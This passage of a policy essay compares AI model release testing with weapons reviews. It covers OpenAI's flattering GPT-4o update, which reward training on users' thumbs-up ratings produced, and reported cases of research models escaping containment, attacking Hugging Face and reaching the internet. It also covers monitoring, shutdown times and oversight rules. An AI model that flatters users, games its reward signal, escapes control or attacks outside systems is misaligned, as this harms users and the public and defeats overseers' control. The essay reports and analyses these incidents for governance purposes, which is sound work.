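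Outside enforcement also exists, but so far it has relied on older laws. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which experimental models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents, and that OpenAI had missed earlier signs of escapes. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims. The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

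No court has decided whether the allegations are true. Still, a state that skips its weapons reviews is unlikely to have to defend itself in court. The claim about neglected duties therefore seems a poor fit for a large company that sells in California. It better fits smaller developers and kinds of harm that the law does not cover.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of testing before an update involved GPT-4o, then the default model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew an update within days because it had made the model flatter users. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the failure.

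The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of the chatbot's memory of each user. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In this kind of training, a scoring system rates the model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers that score well. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

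OpenAI tested the combined model in four ways before release:

- Automated tests measured its skill at mathematics, coding and conversation, along with its personality.
- Safety tests looked mostly at what a malicious user could do with it, and at its answers on subjects such as suicide.
- Experienced staff talked to it at length, in what they called "vibe checks".
- A small number of users tried it while the company compared their reactions with those to the old version.

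The automated results generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version. None of the tests required for release measured flattery, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time and were already researching related problems. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI decided to rely on the favourable results instead.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version praised bad ideas, encouraged anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it also supported delusions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it reduced the problem by changing the standing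 instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Testing with more users would not have helped. If people tend to press thumbs-up when a chatbot flatters them, a trial with a million users produces the same wrong result as a trial with a thousand, with greater statistical confidence. Ukrainian drone makers who rely on footage from crews have a similar problem, because the crews, like the chatbot users, are not well placed to notice the harm.

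The decision to release also resembles the Patriot and Gettysburg accidents, in which people had seen signs of a fault but those in charge gave those signs too little weight. OpenAI later said that it would let such doubts block a release even when the numbers looked good, and that it would add tests for flattery. It also said that it would treat deception, unreliability and problems with personality as possible reasons to block a release. Until then, it had used its tests for deception and hallucination mostly to track progress.

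OpenAI does not mention pressure from competitors in its account, so the episode is weak evidence that competition shortens testing. It is better evidence about small updates, since the company expected this one to be subtle. OpenAI did not announce the change in advance and said little in its release notes about what was different.

### What a delay costs a company

Delay puts an AI company at a disadvantage to its competitors. Anthropic recently put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

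OpenAI anticipated the same pressure in its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy it adopted in April 2025 for the most severe risks. If another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the overall risk has changed and publicly announce the adjustment, and it must keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Even with these conditions, the clause allows the least careful company to influence how careful the others are.

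Even so, both companies have recently accepted delays. Anthropic has stopped general releases of new frontier models until it improves the software that detects misuse. It has also moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after one of them gained limited internet access. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 per cent.

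Amodei explains such choices partly by a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Those companies, he writes, then almost always take more interest in that practice. This is an anecdote from someone who benefits if people believe it, and Amodei also calls the race to the bottom "very real". OpenAI's restraint has another explanation, because most of it followed the attack on Hugging Face. A company that has just had a serious accident, and may face a lawsuit over it, has reasons to slow down that may fade after a quiet year.

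Delay does less harm in AI development than in war. If a Ukrainian brigade waits a month for a better test report, soldiers may die. An AI company that waits as long mostly loses money and competitive position, though some users also go without a better product or a security fix. A government can therefore justify ordering an AI company to wait much more easily than it can justify ordering an army to.

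### When a changed model counts as new

Laws and company policies use different measures of how much a model must change before it needs new testing or reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills, European law and company frameworks up to June 2026, finds that governments disagree on key definitions. It warns that such details have often held up legislation.

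California's SB 53 applies to "a substantially modified version" of a frontier model but does not seem to define the phrase. The state's technology department must review the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer every year, but none of those would settle how much modification is substantial. Companies therefore make the first decision about whether a change is substantial, as the U.S. Army does when it decides whether a retrained drone is still the capability its lawyers approved.

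Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties if the change uses more than about a third of the computing power that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. When the original developer keeps training its own model, the result counts as the same model, and the developer must keep its documentation up to date.

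A numerical threshold is easier to apply than an adjective, and two lawyers should get the same answer from it. But computing power is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. In the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, training a model on 6,000 flawed examples was enough to make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. That training probably takes far less than a thousandth of the computing power needed to train the original model, so it would fall below the European threshold.

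OpenAI's framework is based on capabilities instead. It covers new frontier models, changes in how people can use an existing model, and incremental updates that prove unexpectedly capable. The company has to test an incremental update to learn whether the policy required testing it.

In May 2026 OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it complies with Californian and European rules. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reassesses its safety reports every six months and revises them if further training changes a model's capabilities. GPT-4o received five major updates in its first year, so six-monthly reassessments would have covered two or three at a time.

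The table applies each rule to an update like the one OpenAI withdrew, assuming the model is large enough for the rule to cover it.

| Rule | What triggers a new report or test | Would the flattering update count? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A new or substantially modified model | Unclear | In force since January 2026 |
| European guidelines | For another company's model, a change using over a third of the original computing power | No, but the developer must update its documents | Issued July 2025 |
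| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A new frontier model, new conditions of use, or an unexpected rise in capability | Probably not | OpenAI began rewriting it in August 2026 |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Six months passing, or a change in capability | Probably not before the next reassessment | Published May 2026 |

The update made GPT-4o more flattering without making it noticeably more capable, so it would not set off most of these triggers. They are reasonable triggers for the risk that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but they are much less suited to behavioural faults, which a small update can introduce and which affect everyone who uses the model. The next definition could add a trigger for behaviour, such as a specified drop in a model's scores on tests for flattery or deception. Running those tests on every update would take little work, because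 a computer can do it overnight.

Congress could replace the Californian definition. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill from June that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses an AI developer's blueprint from the same week, which proposed writing SB 53 and similar laws into federal law and then overriding the states. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Congress has not passed any of these plans, and SB 53 remains in force.

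### How long outside testers get

Searches found no public figure for how many days outside testers have had with any recent model, or how many days reviewers have had with a weapon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that company policies commonly set timelines for tests before deployment, during training and after deployment. But a company could keep a promise to test before release with either two days of testing or two months.

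Outside assessors have recently gained more access to AI companies. Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and in November METR published its finding that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. On 16 November OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would begin assessments inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. These assessors look more independent than the advisers Wood and Hamilton would place in defence firms, who would speak only when the firm asked, although OpenAI's programme is a pilot and the company wrote the rules.

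The federal government has had a voluntary 30-day window for testing frontier models since June 2026, when the White House issued its executive order on advanced AI. Thirty days is probably long enough to find many serious faults in a major release, but it does not suit small updates. A company that changed its model every two weeks would have two newer versions by the time the government finished testing the first. In practice, the window would apply only to large releases, and each company would have to decide which of its releases were large. Because the window is voluntary, a company competing closely with others could shorten or skip it. Outsiders could not tell whether a participating company had given the government 30 days or three unless someone published the dates.

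More is known about whether developers publish safety reports. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that it published system cards, its reports on safety testing, for "big new launches". It published none for the flattering update, but promised to explain the known limitations of later incremental updates. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish their reports no later than release. OpenAI still publishes a system card for each of its most advanced models, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Developers therefore have a stronger duty to report on large releases than they did in 2025, the opposite of what the weapons record would lead one to expect. There is no comparable evidence for smaller updates.

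### Safety reviews and waiting periods in November 2026

OpenAI described its current procedure on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model moves from research to use by employees and then to public release, and the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move. During research the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust training alone to make a model behave. Before employees can use a model for ordinary work, testers check whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Public release requires further safety tests and a review of the alarms raised during employees' use. Outside organisations test only the most capable models.

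OpenAI's procedure resembles the Pentagon's two-stage senior review under Directive 3000.09, but adds a middle stage. This stage is useful because the company sees how a model behaves in thousands of real tasks before the public gets it. The weakness of both systems is that the organisation that wants to use the product also approves it. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

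In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposes giving some of that power to the government. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, details the proposal. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models for biological, cyber and other dangers, and for signs that humans could lose control of them. The government could block a release or even an internal training run, through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with nearly as much access as employees, as bank examiners do in banks. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei had already written in June that the government should block or reverse releases that fail high safety standards. The power to reverse a release would matter most for faults that appear only in use.

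Amodei also proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap between the two figures as a sign of the pressure on companies to keep pace. Some of the gap may have a more innocent cause, since a law would also bind Anthropic's rivals and the voluntary wait does not.

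The waiting period does not delay public release, and the published commitment includes no promise of outside testing during it. A company could leave a model idle for 14 days and learn nothing more about it. The wait would be more useful if testers received the finished model on the first day and could extend the wait after finding a serious problem.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He optimistically supposes that AI systems might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level once they can improve themselves. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which might give governments time to react. His objection is convincing if the purpose is to slow AI development as a whole, but 14 days of full access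 could still reveal a good deal when testing one model.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own essay the same day, calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes. According to Parekh, they did not specify a waiting period, a role for government or a means of enforcement. An agreement without these would be about as easy to ignore as Article 36.

### Withdrawing, watching and restricting a model

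A company that runs a model on its own computers can release it to a few users first, watch what it does, and withdraw it from everyone at once. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day, whereas the Army needed ten days to get corrected Patriot software to Dhahran.

An invented example shows how much a staged release helps. Suppose an update causes serious harm in one conversation out of 100,000. Testers who try 3,000 prompts have a 3 per cent chance of seeing it. If the company first releases the update to 5 million people and each has one conversation in the first week, about 50 will be seriously harmed, and good monitoring might detect the pattern. If the company releases it to 500 million people at once, the figure is about 5,000. A staged release can therefore find faults that testing before release would miss, but some users will be harmed before the fault is found.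 The example also assumes that the monitors can recognise the harm, which they could not do if they measured only whether users were pleased.

Withdrawal works poorly for harm that is quick or permanent. The attack on Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI had not released. In September, when another research model reached the internet, monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began to look three minutes later, but the model's work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, so much of the remaining delay will be the time people take to decide to give one. Once a company has published a model's weights for download, it cannot recall the model, just as a factory cannot recall a drone after launch.

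AI models are harder to approve than weapons because they have more varied uses. A reviewer can recommend limiting a drone to open country, but the same AI model writes code, answers questions about medicines and talks to people in distress, and an update that improves one of these can make another worse. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI pointed out that a single default personality cannot suit 500 million people across every culture. Companies can still impose some restrictions. OpenAI limits its strongest abilities in cyber defence and the life sciences to vetted users, which is its closest equivalent to a finding of "lawful with restrictions".

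### What still applies to AI models

Because of these differences, the general prediction does not hold. At OpenAI and Anthropic, checks on major releases seem to have grown in 2026, with new laws, outside assessors and costly delays. Both companies are rich and closely watched, so the same may not be true of developers with less money or less exposure to legal action in California.

The prediction holds up better for small updates. Like the army that sends its lawyers ten updates out of a hundred, a company could test its large releases thoroughly, publish a long report on each, and release most other changes with much lighter checks. The safeguards suggested earlier for drones would also help. The company would fully test a few small updates chosen at random, and it would compare every update with the last fully tested version, so that a model that became slightly more flattering each month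 would eventually fail.

Dates and counts would also be more useful than more descriptions of procedure. A transparency report could state when outside testers received the final version, when they finished, and how many updates the company had released since the last full assessment. None of this would help an attacker or reveal a valuable trade secret. California could ask for this information under a revised SB 53, and companies that already give testers plenty of time have good reason to publish it first.

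On the Gettysburg, as with GPT-4o, people had noticed a problem, but their warning stopped nothing. An AI company could give a few experienced testers the power to hold back any update for a week without having to prove their case. If they used it five times a year and were right once, they would delay minor improvements by a total of five weeks. In April 2025, a week's hold would have given OpenAI time to build a test for flattery, which its release process did not yet include.
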